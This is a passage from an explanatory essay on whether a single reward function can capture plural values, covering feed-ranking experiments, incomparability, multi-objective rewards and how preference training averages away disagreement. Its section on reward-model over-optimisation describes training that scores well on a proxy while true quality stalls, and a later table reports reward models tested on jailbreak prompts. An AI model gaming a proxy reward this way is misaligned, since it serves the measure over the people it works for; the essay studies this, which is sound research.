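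Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so a user who keeps answering infuriating posts may be shown more of them. The explanation is plausible, but the data on users' own behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and few of those were replies. Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

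### Feeds with other goals

If ranking a feed by engagement crowds out other values, a ranking that includes those values should do better on them. Researchers can now test this without a platform's help by using a browser extension to reorder the feed before the user sees it.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the opposing party, and a browser extension moved them up in some people's feeds and down in others'. According to Northeastern University, the researchers removed no posts, and people who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, while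 people who saw more became about 2 points cooler.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial, which ran for six months around the 2024 American election. They assigned 9,386 people either to the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from 95 credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

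The effect is small, and only three of the ten main outcomes showed a clear change, so chance could have played some part. But all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. Another limitation is that the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones.

The alternatives had drawbacks that no single number would have shown. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the added news and a feed that challenged political stereotypes. The added news was meant to improve users' knowledge of current events. It did not measurably do so, but it did reduce polarisation. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

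The increase in time spent on X fits poorly with the theorem's assumption of a fixed stock of resources. If X had already been getting as much of people's time as possible, a different ranking could not have increased it. X could evidently have reduced polarisation a little without doing any worse on its own objective. On Facebook there does seem to have been a trade-off, though the platform's loss was small.

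Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's own ranking with a chronological feed among 4,965 users over seven weeks in 2023. Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, engagement rose by 0.14 SD, and views on policy and current affairs moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. People will judge that shift as good or bad depending on their politics, but an engagement score would not measure it. The switch had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties, which suggests that the reactions Milli and colleagues recorded after single tweets may not last.

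People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists when the feed became chronological. A platform that corrects its measure may therefore be unable to reverse the old measure's effects.

### When developers over-optimise a reward model

A reward model is also a proxy, because it is trained on a limited number of human comparisons. Training a language model hard against it can produce answers that score highly but that people would not like. Even if the reward model estimated people's preferences perfectly, developers would still have to decide how to combine them when people disagree.

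In 2023 Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that they could see true quality as well as the proxy. Quality first rose with the square root of the divergence, a measure of how far a model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and beyond some point it stalled or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how this limit depends on the amount of preference data. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

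√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. While K is the smaller of the two, further optimisation can help. Once K is larger than log M, the comparisons contain too little information to justify moving further, and the developer risks optimising the reward model's errors.

Under this formula, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, using a large model as the judge and smaller ones as proxies. The formula accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation in peak quality in every setting, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several. The sharply diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact curve, but nobody has yet checked either with human judges in this setup.

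Sometimes optimizing a proxy brings no benefit even at the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. The answers showed more of every rewarded feature and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the reasoning did not improve and the true reward stayed close to zero throughout.

### Testing the remedies

The obvious remedy is to add the missing attributes. This works perfectly in the library, where an assistant that counts all three areas stops at (3, 3, 3). Real lists are never complete, so it matters how much a nearly complete one helps. Suppose the library has ten aims and 90 units of effort, and value is again the sum of square roots. The best division gives a value of 30. A proxy that omits one aim ends at 28.5, and one that omits eight ends at 13.4, so a longer list is clearly worth having. With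 logarithms, however, omitting even one aim removes the lower limit on value, so a list of nine aims is no safer in the end than a list of two.

Measuring more attributes also costs more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a platform can measure advertising revenue easily, but the quality of engagement is more expensive to measure, and the well-being of a community can hardly be measured at all. Attributes are often left out of a proxy because they are expensive or difficult to measure.

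Another remedy is to forbid side effects. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute as it found it, then any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true value. But this also preserves a bad starting point. A library that begins at (1, 1, 7) and keeps the 7 fixed has only two units to divide between loans and range, and they are already divided in the best way, so its value stays at 4.65 instead of reaching 5.20. A minimum of three units for minority-language readers would work much better, but only someone who had already noticed those readers could set it. Researchers have proposed penalising large changes to the world in general, to protect attributes that nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

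Revising the proxy regularly avoids some of these difficulties. At (1, 1, 7), one more unit of effort adds about 0.41 to true value if spent on loans or range and 0.18 if spent on services for minority-language readers, so a proxy that counts loans and range favors the more valuable uses of effort. At (4, 4, 1), another unit adds about 0.24 if spent on loans or range and 0.41 if spent on those services, so the managers should change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who always puts the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy can get steady improvement, provided the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

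Revision and a ban on side effects work best together. The managers could freeze range at 1 and let the assistant balance the other two areas, which gives (4, 1, 4), with a value of 5.00. They could then freeze loans at 4 and let it balance the rest, which gives (4, 2.5, 2.5), with a value of 5.16. Further rounds approach the best division, even though the assistant never optimises more than two areas at a time.

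This requires managers who can see how the omitted areas are doing, even if they can't express them in a reward function. A librarian can do this without a formula by noticing that Tigrinya readers have stopped coming. Revision is much less useful when the damage is hard to see or undo, as it was for the X users who kept following the accounts the algorithm had shown them.

### When a partial measure does little harm

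A partial measure is fairly safe when people optimise it weakly, as when a manager checks the loan figures only once a year. Stopping powerful software early can give similar protection. Marklund and colleagues find that limiting an AI system's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The library would do best with an assistant that stopped at (3, 3, 3), but it is hard to know where to stop while the proxy is still rising.

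The risk is also smaller when the omitted value does not compete with the proxy. If the assistant increases loans by correcting a faulty catalogue, Somali readers can find their books more easily too. Stray and colleagues' result on X suggests that large systems can have room to improve the proxy without harming other values. But a firm that optimises for years will probably use up these easy gains first, then start improving the proxy at the expense of values it does not measure.

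Someone else may also protect the omitted value. If the council pays a Somali-speaking librarian from a separate budget, an assistant that optimises book loans cannot move that money. But the assistant could still recommend fewer Somali books, so the librarian would also need some control over the recommendations.

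## Can one reward function represent plural values?

In the library example with nine units of effort, the assistant's proxy left something out, but true value was still one number, the sum of three square roots. A value pluralist may doubt that such a number always exists. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, proposed that it does. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Mathematicians have shown that the hypothesis holds for only some ways of ranking options, and they have identified which ones.

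### When one number is enough

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four conditions on preferences between options, which can be gambles.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
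| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change their order |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |

They proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when we can assign each option a number, its utility, so that preferred options have higher utilities and the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes.

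The numbers can come from preferences. Suppose the library's managers prefer a Somali collection to new thrillers, and new thrillers to no new books. The collection gets 1 and buying no new books gets 0. If the managers think the thrillers are exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the collection and a 40 per cent chance of no new books, the thrillers get 0.6. This method doesn't require a common unit for fairness and pleasure, so a pluralist who can rank every option and every gamble can use one number without giving up pluralism. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maintains that a reward function can encode only goals that exclude both incomparability and incommensurability. The paper is right about incomparability, but the lack of a common unit is not an obstacle if people can still rank the options.

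Learning systems usually receive a reward after each step, and engineers prefer it to depend only on the latest step. Such a reward is called Markov. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which leads to the formula

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The value of a step t followed by a future h is the reward for the step plus γ times the value of the future, where γ is between 0 and 1. γ can depend on the step but not on the future.

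Some ordinary goals violate this condition. Suppose the library wants its assistant to recommend a Somali novel after a thriller and a thriller after a Somali novel. The Somali novel must then be worth more than the thriller in the first case and less in the second, but the formula gives each future one value whatever came before. In this case, a simple fix is to include the last recommendation in the assistant's record of its situation and reward a change to the other kind of book. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

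### The small-improvement argument

Memory does not help when completeness fails. The main argument that completeness fails has the same structure as Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers in law and music. Suppose the library can afford either a Somali reading room (A) or weekly music sessions for children (B), and the staff judge that neither is better. A reading room with one extra lamp (A+) is better than A, but the staff still don't judge it better than the music sessions.

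No assignment of real numbers fits these judgements. Of two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Since neither A nor B is better, u(A) must equal u(B). Since A+ is better than A, u(A+) must be larger than u(A), and so larger than u(B). But then A+ would be better than B, which the staff deny. The proof uses only the order of the numbers, so it also rules out numbers that only show places in a ranking.

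Giving each option a range of values does not help if the music sessions, B, can also have a small improvement, B+, that does not make them better than A. With ranges, one option is better than another if and only if its whole range is higher, so B+ must lie wholly above B. If the top of B's range is at least as high as the top of A's, B+ also lies wholly above A, which wrongly makes it better than A. If the top of A's range is higher, A+ is wrongly made better than B for the same reason. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value cannot represent options that are on a par.

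Parity is Chang's fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, and options on a par are still comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chang's example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. The example uses a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang thinks that such a small difference between neighbours cannot make one comparable to Mozart and the other not. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, so he must then be comparable to everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. This argument resembles the puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet repeating that step leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

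Chang complained in the New Statesman (2021) that AI treats values as if they were quantities like length or weight. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a research project Chang now leads on AI decisions about values. Under this approach, people would make the hard choices, and the system would learn from the commitments they make.

A rival explanation is that the staff are only uncertain. One project may be much better, and if they don't know which, one more lamp won't settle the question. This explains well why they hesitate to call A+ better than B, but less well why they have no preference about what to do. Someone who gave definite odds to each possibility could work out each project's average value and rank all the projects by it. Uncertainty could therefore explain the lack of preference only if the staff were also unsure of the odds.

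Other philosophers deny that incomparable options are possible. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue from how comparative words work in ordinary language that if two things can each be ranked for goodness, one must be at least as good as the other. One of their arguments relies on the principle that if x is good and y is not, x is better than y. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to the arguments from that principle in *In defense of value incomparability*. The dispute is still open, but an engineer who collects people's judgements will find the pattern in them whichever side is right.

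Preference training makes the pattern hard to see because raters usually have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person forced to choose between incomparable answers may pick at random and therefore look irrational to the system. Suppose a rater chooses A+ over A 99 times in 100 but picks at random between B and either of them. A typical reward model calculates the probability of each choice from the difference between two rewards. The even split between A and B implies that their rewards are equal, so the model predicts that the rater will also choose A+ over B 99 times in 100, when the true figure is 50.

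Benavoli and colleagues would drop the assumption of completeness and let the system represent its uncertainty about what people want. Developers could start by adding an "I can't compare these" button. They would need to interpret the results with some care, since a tired rater might press the button to save effort.

### What weighted sums cannot choose

A goal can also cause problems when people can rank every option. Suppose the library has three plans, with payoffs for English readers and Tigrinya readers of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A weighted sum multiplies the payoffs by fixed weights, w and 1 − w, and adds them, so the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the balanced plan never scores highest, whatever the weights.

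The balanced plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan on the list is better for one group without being worse for the other. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses the classical result that positive weights always select a Pareto-optimal plan. Positive weights cannot select every such plan, however. If the balanced plan scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

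A nonlinear rule can choose (4, 4). The simplest is max-min, which picks the plan whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoffs are 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced plan wins. It also wins if we add the square roots of the payoffs, scoring 4 against about 3.2 for each of the others. Both rules still give each plan one number, so this example shows a limit of weighted sums but doesn't rule out other single-number scores.

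Chance complicates max-min, because the managers could toss a coin between the two extreme plans.

| Plan | Average with equal weights | Lowest expected payoff | Expected lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the first two | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each group's expected payoff from the coin toss is 5, so the toss beats the balanced plan if plans are ranked by the lowest expected payoff of any group. But one group is certain to get nothing, so the expected value of the lowest payoff is 0. If the managers toss the coin every week, both groups will do better in the long run than under the balanced plan, but if they are deciding on a building that will stand for fifty years, the fairness of the toss will do little to console the group that loses.

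The version of max-min that uses the expected lowest payoff satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because it averages one number per outcome. The version that uses the lowest expected payoff violates one of them, independence, because it ranks the extreme plans as equal but ranks a coin toss between them above either.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that all the abilities associated with intelligence could arise from maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. Their best evidence was AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It developed opening moves and a sense of territory that earlier programmers had tried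 to build in separately.

This claim is about where abilities come from. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which is about what goals a reward can represent. But they say one reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including "weighted combinations of objectives" and an aversion to risk.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that weighted combinations miss some of the best trade-offs, as in the (4, 4) example. They propose a vector reward, a list with a separate number for each objective. They accept that a single reward can produce knowledge and imitation, but think social intelligence and the full use of language depend on balancing several objectives. For instance, someone may want to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust.

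Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is mixed. Animals have separate drives for food, water and company, but Vamplew and colleagues agree that evolution produced these drives while optimising only reproductive fitness. A single objective can apparently produce a creature with many objectives. They argue more convincingly about what designers should want than about what abilities a single reward could produce.

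Skalse and Abate (2024) formalized part of the objection in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They proved that a single Markov reward can rank all of a system's possible policies (its rules for choosing actions) in the same order as a goal with several rewards only if that goal is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward cannot reproduce the rankings given by max-min applied to expected payoffs, by absolute priorities, or by goals that require one payoff to reach a threshold before another counts.

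A single reward function also fails to represent many goals about what a system *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Rewarding the system for actually returning would set a different goal, and could keep it going back and forth.

Skalse and Abate seem to contradict Silver and colleagues about risk. Suppose a risk-averse person values the square root of total points. This person prefers five certain points, worth 2.24, to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, worth 1.66, although the gamble averages 5.5 points. A Markov reward that ignores the running total cannot express this preference, because the first point adds 1 to the square root and the hundredth adds only 0.05. Skalse and Abate are therefore right about systems that don't keep track of the total. Silver and colleagues are right about systems that do, because each step's reward can then be the increase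 in the square root.

No amount of memory fixes a goal that breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can do so. Suppose the library wants as many loans as possible, provided it can expect at least 50 visits a week from Tigrinya readers:

| Plan | Loans | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50 |
| B | 2,000 | 30 |
| C | 1,000 | 90 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 1,000 | 70 |
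| Coin toss between B and C | 1,500 | 60 |

A is better than B because B has too few visits. But a coin toss between B and C is better than one between A and C, because both tosses give enough visits on average and the first gives more loans. Mixing in C has reversed the order. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a departure from rational preference, but a sensible manager may care about the average, just as a library with a yearly heating budget doesn't need to spend the same amount every week.

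Researchers can train systems on some goals of this kind without turning them into an ordinary reward. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies objectives that score a system's overall pattern of behaviour instead of adding up points. Examples include rewards for exploring widely and penalties for breaking safety limits. When the objective is a sum with fixed weights, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

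### Absolute priorities

Some people want certain values never to give way to others. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences that put safety first, so that any chance of a disaster is worse than any safe option. Such preferences can be complete, but they violate continuity because, if A and B are both safe and A is better, no gamble between A and the disaster is exactly as good as B.

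A single reward can only approximate a strict priority of privacy over loans. Suppose the library's assistant loses a million points for leaking borrowers' records and gains one point per loan. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a leak lowers its expected score by one point, so the assistant will accept that risk for two more loans. A larger penalty only reduces the risk it will accept. Shakerinava and colleagues instead use a list of numbers compared in order of priority, so that loans count only between options that are equally likely to leak records.

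In practice, a large penalty may be enough. If the assistant's options never differ by more than 1,000 loans, and any difference in the chance of a leak is at least one in a million, a penalty above a billion points always puts privacy first. Absolute priority can also be too strict. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the number of loans would rarely affect the choice, and the assistant would choose to lend nothing because that is the safest plan.

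### Leaving some options unranked

Another response is to give up completeness deliberately. In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He based this on philosophers' proofs that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies certain sets of plausible ethical principles. Eckersley proposed either a partially ordered objective, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked, or an uncertain one, which spreads probability over several complete rankings.

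Conflicts between principles remain even under uncertainty. Suppose three principles imply that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Every ranking violates at least one of them, so their chances of being violated add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one principle has a chance of a third or more of being violated. Eckersley proved results of this kind and thought a system should represent such uncertainty openly.

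A partial order is easy to build for the library. Suppose the staff agree that a visit from a Tigrinya reader is worth between 2 and 10 loans, but not on an exact rate. The assistant can treat one plan as better than another only if it is better at every rate in that range. Gaining fifty loans then outweighs losing one visit, but gaining five is neither better nor worse than keeping the visit. The same is true of gaining six, even though six loans are better than five. No single utility function could reproduce this small-improvement pattern.

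Spizzirri describes a more common technique, which keeps every Pareto-optimal option and accepts that some pairs are incomparable. Without a range to limit the exchange rate, even a gain of 50,000 loans for one lost visit would remain unranked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot identify incommensurable options. The library example shows how this could happen, since a list of Pareto-optimal plans mixes hard choices with ones that any librarian could settle quickly.

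A system's uncertainty about values protects people only if the system responds to it, for example by asking them or by offering several options. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains systems on a distribution of reward functions and scores sets of actions, which encourages variety. The training objective is still a single number, the average over the reward functions. For a system that chooses one action at a time, averaging would produce a new complete ranking.

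A system that leaves options unranked also needs a rule for choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the rule that any option is acceptable if no other is better. Following this rule can lead to losses over time. The assistant could exchange a plan with six extra loans for one with an extra visit, then exchange that for one with five extra loans. The rule allows both exchanges, but the library has lost a loan. The assistant can guard against this simply by remembering the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them. Chang's answer is that someone choosing between options on a par can commit to one, which gives them a new reason to stick with it.

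### Hard choices as political choices

If the staff leave the rate open between 2 and 10 loans per visit, an engineer may choose 5 when writing the code. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that decisions like this are political. They adapt Chang's idea of parity, which concerns one person's options, to a system whose users, owners and neighbours have different interests and unequal power.

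Dobbe and colleagues link three explanations of why a design goal is vague to the remedies their proponents favour. People who think there is a right answer that nobody yet knows try to learn it from users' preferences. People who think values cannot all fit in one scheme defend the right to refuse a system. People who think the vagueness lies in how communities use words like "fair" look for a definition that produces equitable outcomes. Dobbe and colleagues consider each remedy incomplete on its own. They want developers to state whom a system serves and how others can hold it to account, and to treat dissent as a sign that the design may need to change.

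This argument is convincing about the exchange rate, because more data about loans would not show that 5 is correct, and Tigrinya readers have a stake in the answer. It is less helpful for an assistant that makes thousands of recommendations a day, since no committee could discuss each one. The staff and readers would have to agree on a rate or range in advance and review it when people object. Dobbe and colleagues offer a framework for these discussions but no rule for ending them when the parties still disagree.

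Political disagreement is also different from parity. Readers could disagree about the library's plans even if each of them had a complete ranking, with no hard choices. Developers who pool preferences from many people face that problem even if a separate reward function could fully represent each person's values.

### Describing a choice afterwards

Defenders of a single reward can reply that a system has to act. The library will build the reading room, hold the music sessions or do neither, and whichever it chooses, someone can describe the choice as maximising a number. Silver and colleagues point out that a suitably chosen reward can in principle encode any behaviour. Such a reward is easy to construct for a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. If that action earns 1 point and every other action earns 0, the policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate accept this result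 and call the problem "rather trivial" when it is posed this way.

The result does undermine some criticisms of using a single reward. A system with one reward need not behave in a crude or one-sided way, since a reward could be written for a librarian who balances many values. Giving the system a list of separate objectives also doesn't remove the need to choose between them when they conflict, because the system still has to act.

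But the designer needs the reward before the behaviour exists, and to give 1 point for each right action, the designer would already have to know the right action in every situation. Training also rarely finds the best possible policy, as Skalse and Abate note, so the reward needs to rank imperfect policies sensibly. A reward of 1 or 0 can't do this, because it gives a slightly worse book and an insulting reply the same score of 0.

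A reward assigned after a choice can also misdescribe what people value. If the staff pick the reading room although neither project is better, a reward of 1 for the room and 0 for the music sessions records a preference they never had. A system trained on that reward might later give up something valuable to avoid holding music sessions.

Defenders can strengthen the reply by appealing to consistency. A system that keeps trading in circles wastes resources, and a fixed exchange rate would prevent this. But any fixed rate between 2 and 10 loans per visit would prevent it equally well, as would remembering past choices, so consistency doesn't determine how much the library should value a visit.

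Vamplew and colleagues point out that a system that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when people change their minds, because it can learn about each objective while following the current trade-off. If the library raises its rate from 3 loans per visit to 8, an assistant that has learned to predict loans and visits separately can recalculate the combined score, while one that has learned only that score may have to be retrained.

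## What does training on preferences do to disagreement?

Even if a single reward function could represent any one reader's values, readers would still disagree, and preference training has to turn all their choices into one set of rewards. Suppose the library shows 100 readers two answers to a question about a popular novel. Answer A gives the book's shelf, and Answer B gives the shelf and adds that the library has the book in Somali and Tigrinya. Eighty readers choose A because they find the extra line distracting, and twenty choose B.

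### From votes to behaviour

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a reward, r, and predicts people's choices from the gap between two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted split is even. For the predicted share choosing A to be 80 per cent, A's reward must exceed B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

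The developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting version. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting version gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trained version does. In the objective that *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sets out, training maximises the average of

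r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum this expression has the same value for every answer, because otherwise the assistant could gain by shifting a little probability to an answer with a higher value. It follows that π(y) is proportional to

π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

If the starting version gives A and B equally often, the trained version's odds of giving A are 4^(1/β) to 1, which is 4 to 1 when β is 1, 16 to 1 when β is 0.5, and about a million to 1 when β is 0.1. The table shows how often the trained assistant gives answer A in this example and two variations.

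| β | 80% choose A, even start | 60% choose A, even start | 80% choose A, but the starting version gives A only 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 55% | 33% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 69% | 80% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

The votes are the same within each column, and the reward model predicts them perfectly. The minority's answer disappears because the assistant optimises harder. At β = 1, the assistant reproduces the readers' split only if it gave both answers equally often before training. With a weak penalty, it gives the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is only 60 per cent. Uniform answers from real models would therefore be unsurprising, although the formula describes ideal training and uniformity can have other causes.

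Discarding the minority answer is sometimes right. If one in five readers misread the library's timetable, nobody would want the assistant to give one in five people the wrong closing time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats all disagreement as noise around a shared truth. Readers who want a book in Tigrinya haven't made a mistake, but an 80–20 split looks the same in the data whether it comes from carelessness or from different needs.

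Many developers discard disagreement before training begins. According to Halpern and colleagues, they often replace the individual votes on a pair of answers with one label for the majority's choice. A majority of 51 per cent then counts as much as one of 99 per cent.

### What a vote leaves out

Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose each of the eighty readers loses one point to annoyance at the extra line in answer B, and each of the other twenty gains ten points from it. Answer B is then better by an average of 1.2 points per reader. If each of the twenty gained only a tenth of a point, answer A would be better, but the votes would be the same.

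Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more serious example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money to go to college.

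People choose more consistently when they care more, so in principle several choices from the same person can reveal how strongly they feel. With only one comparison per person, an even split could come from a population that is indifferent or from two camps that feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. The time people take to choose can also partly reveal how strongly they feel.

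Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled votes rank answers correctly by average value if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent between answers. These conditions are plausible when raters differ only in small, unsystematic ways. The first condition fails in the library example, where opinions vary far more about the extra line than about the shelf number.

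Giving little weight to strong feelings can also be a safeguard. If the assistant maximised average value, a few readers who reported unbearable distress at any mention of a certain religion could outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### A hidden voting rule

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is an answer's average share of the vote against the other answers in the comparisons.

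When the Bradley–Terry model is fitted as closely as possible to the votes, its predicted average vote share for each answer equals the actual one. The model also predicts a higher share for an answer with a higher reward against any given opponent. Ranking the answers by reward must therefore give the same order as ranking them by average vote share.

Suppose 100 readers compare a short summary of a novel, a detailed summary, and a clumsier version of the detailed one. Sixty rank the short summary first, the detailed one second, and the clumsy one last. The other forty rank the detailed summary first, the clumsy one second, and the short one last.

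| | Against short | Against detailed | Against clumsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short summary wins a majority against each of the others, but the detailed one has the highest average and so gets the highest reward. Without the clumsy version, the short summary would get it, even though readers' preferences between the short and detailed summaries are the same in both cases. With β at 0.1 and an even start, the assistant gives the short summary 98 per cent of the time when readers compare only those two, and the detailed one about 95 per cent of the time when they compare all three.

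A reasonable defence of Borda's rule is that it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. The detailed summary is nobody's last choice, but only because the other sixty readers put its near-copy last. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of copies may depend on little more than how the developers collected their samples. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. However, someone has to decide what counts as close, and the correction's guarantee assumes that raters barely distinguish between near-copies, which isn't true here.

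Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the sixty readers who like the short summary pretended to prefer the clumsy version to the detailed one, the detailed summary's average would fall to 40 per cent and the short one would win. Paid raters rarely have much reason to do this, but users who know that their ratings will shape a product might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their ranking. This rule would produce the short summary 60 per cent of the time and the detailed one 40 per cent. It therefore preserves disagreement, but it would also sometimes follow the most unreasonable person in the sample.

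The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any reward. Real reward models calculate rewards from features that many answers share, and this can lead them to contradict even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features may rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The same weights have to fit all the other comparisons, and larger differences there can outweigh a small, unanimous one.

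Training can also average away disagreement between two values, rather than between two groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

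| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The combined training data did not identify which question each rater had been answering, so in the model trained on both sets, helpfulness could make up for harm. The researchers then trained models to estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one, and the range was wide where the two standards conflicted. In one version, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32 to 13 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that a developer can detect disagreement and use it without knowing where it came from. Scoring answers this cautiously suits dangerous requests better than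 matters of taste, where it could favour bland answers.

### How much usefulness is lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training at least serves people well on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average value that was possible.

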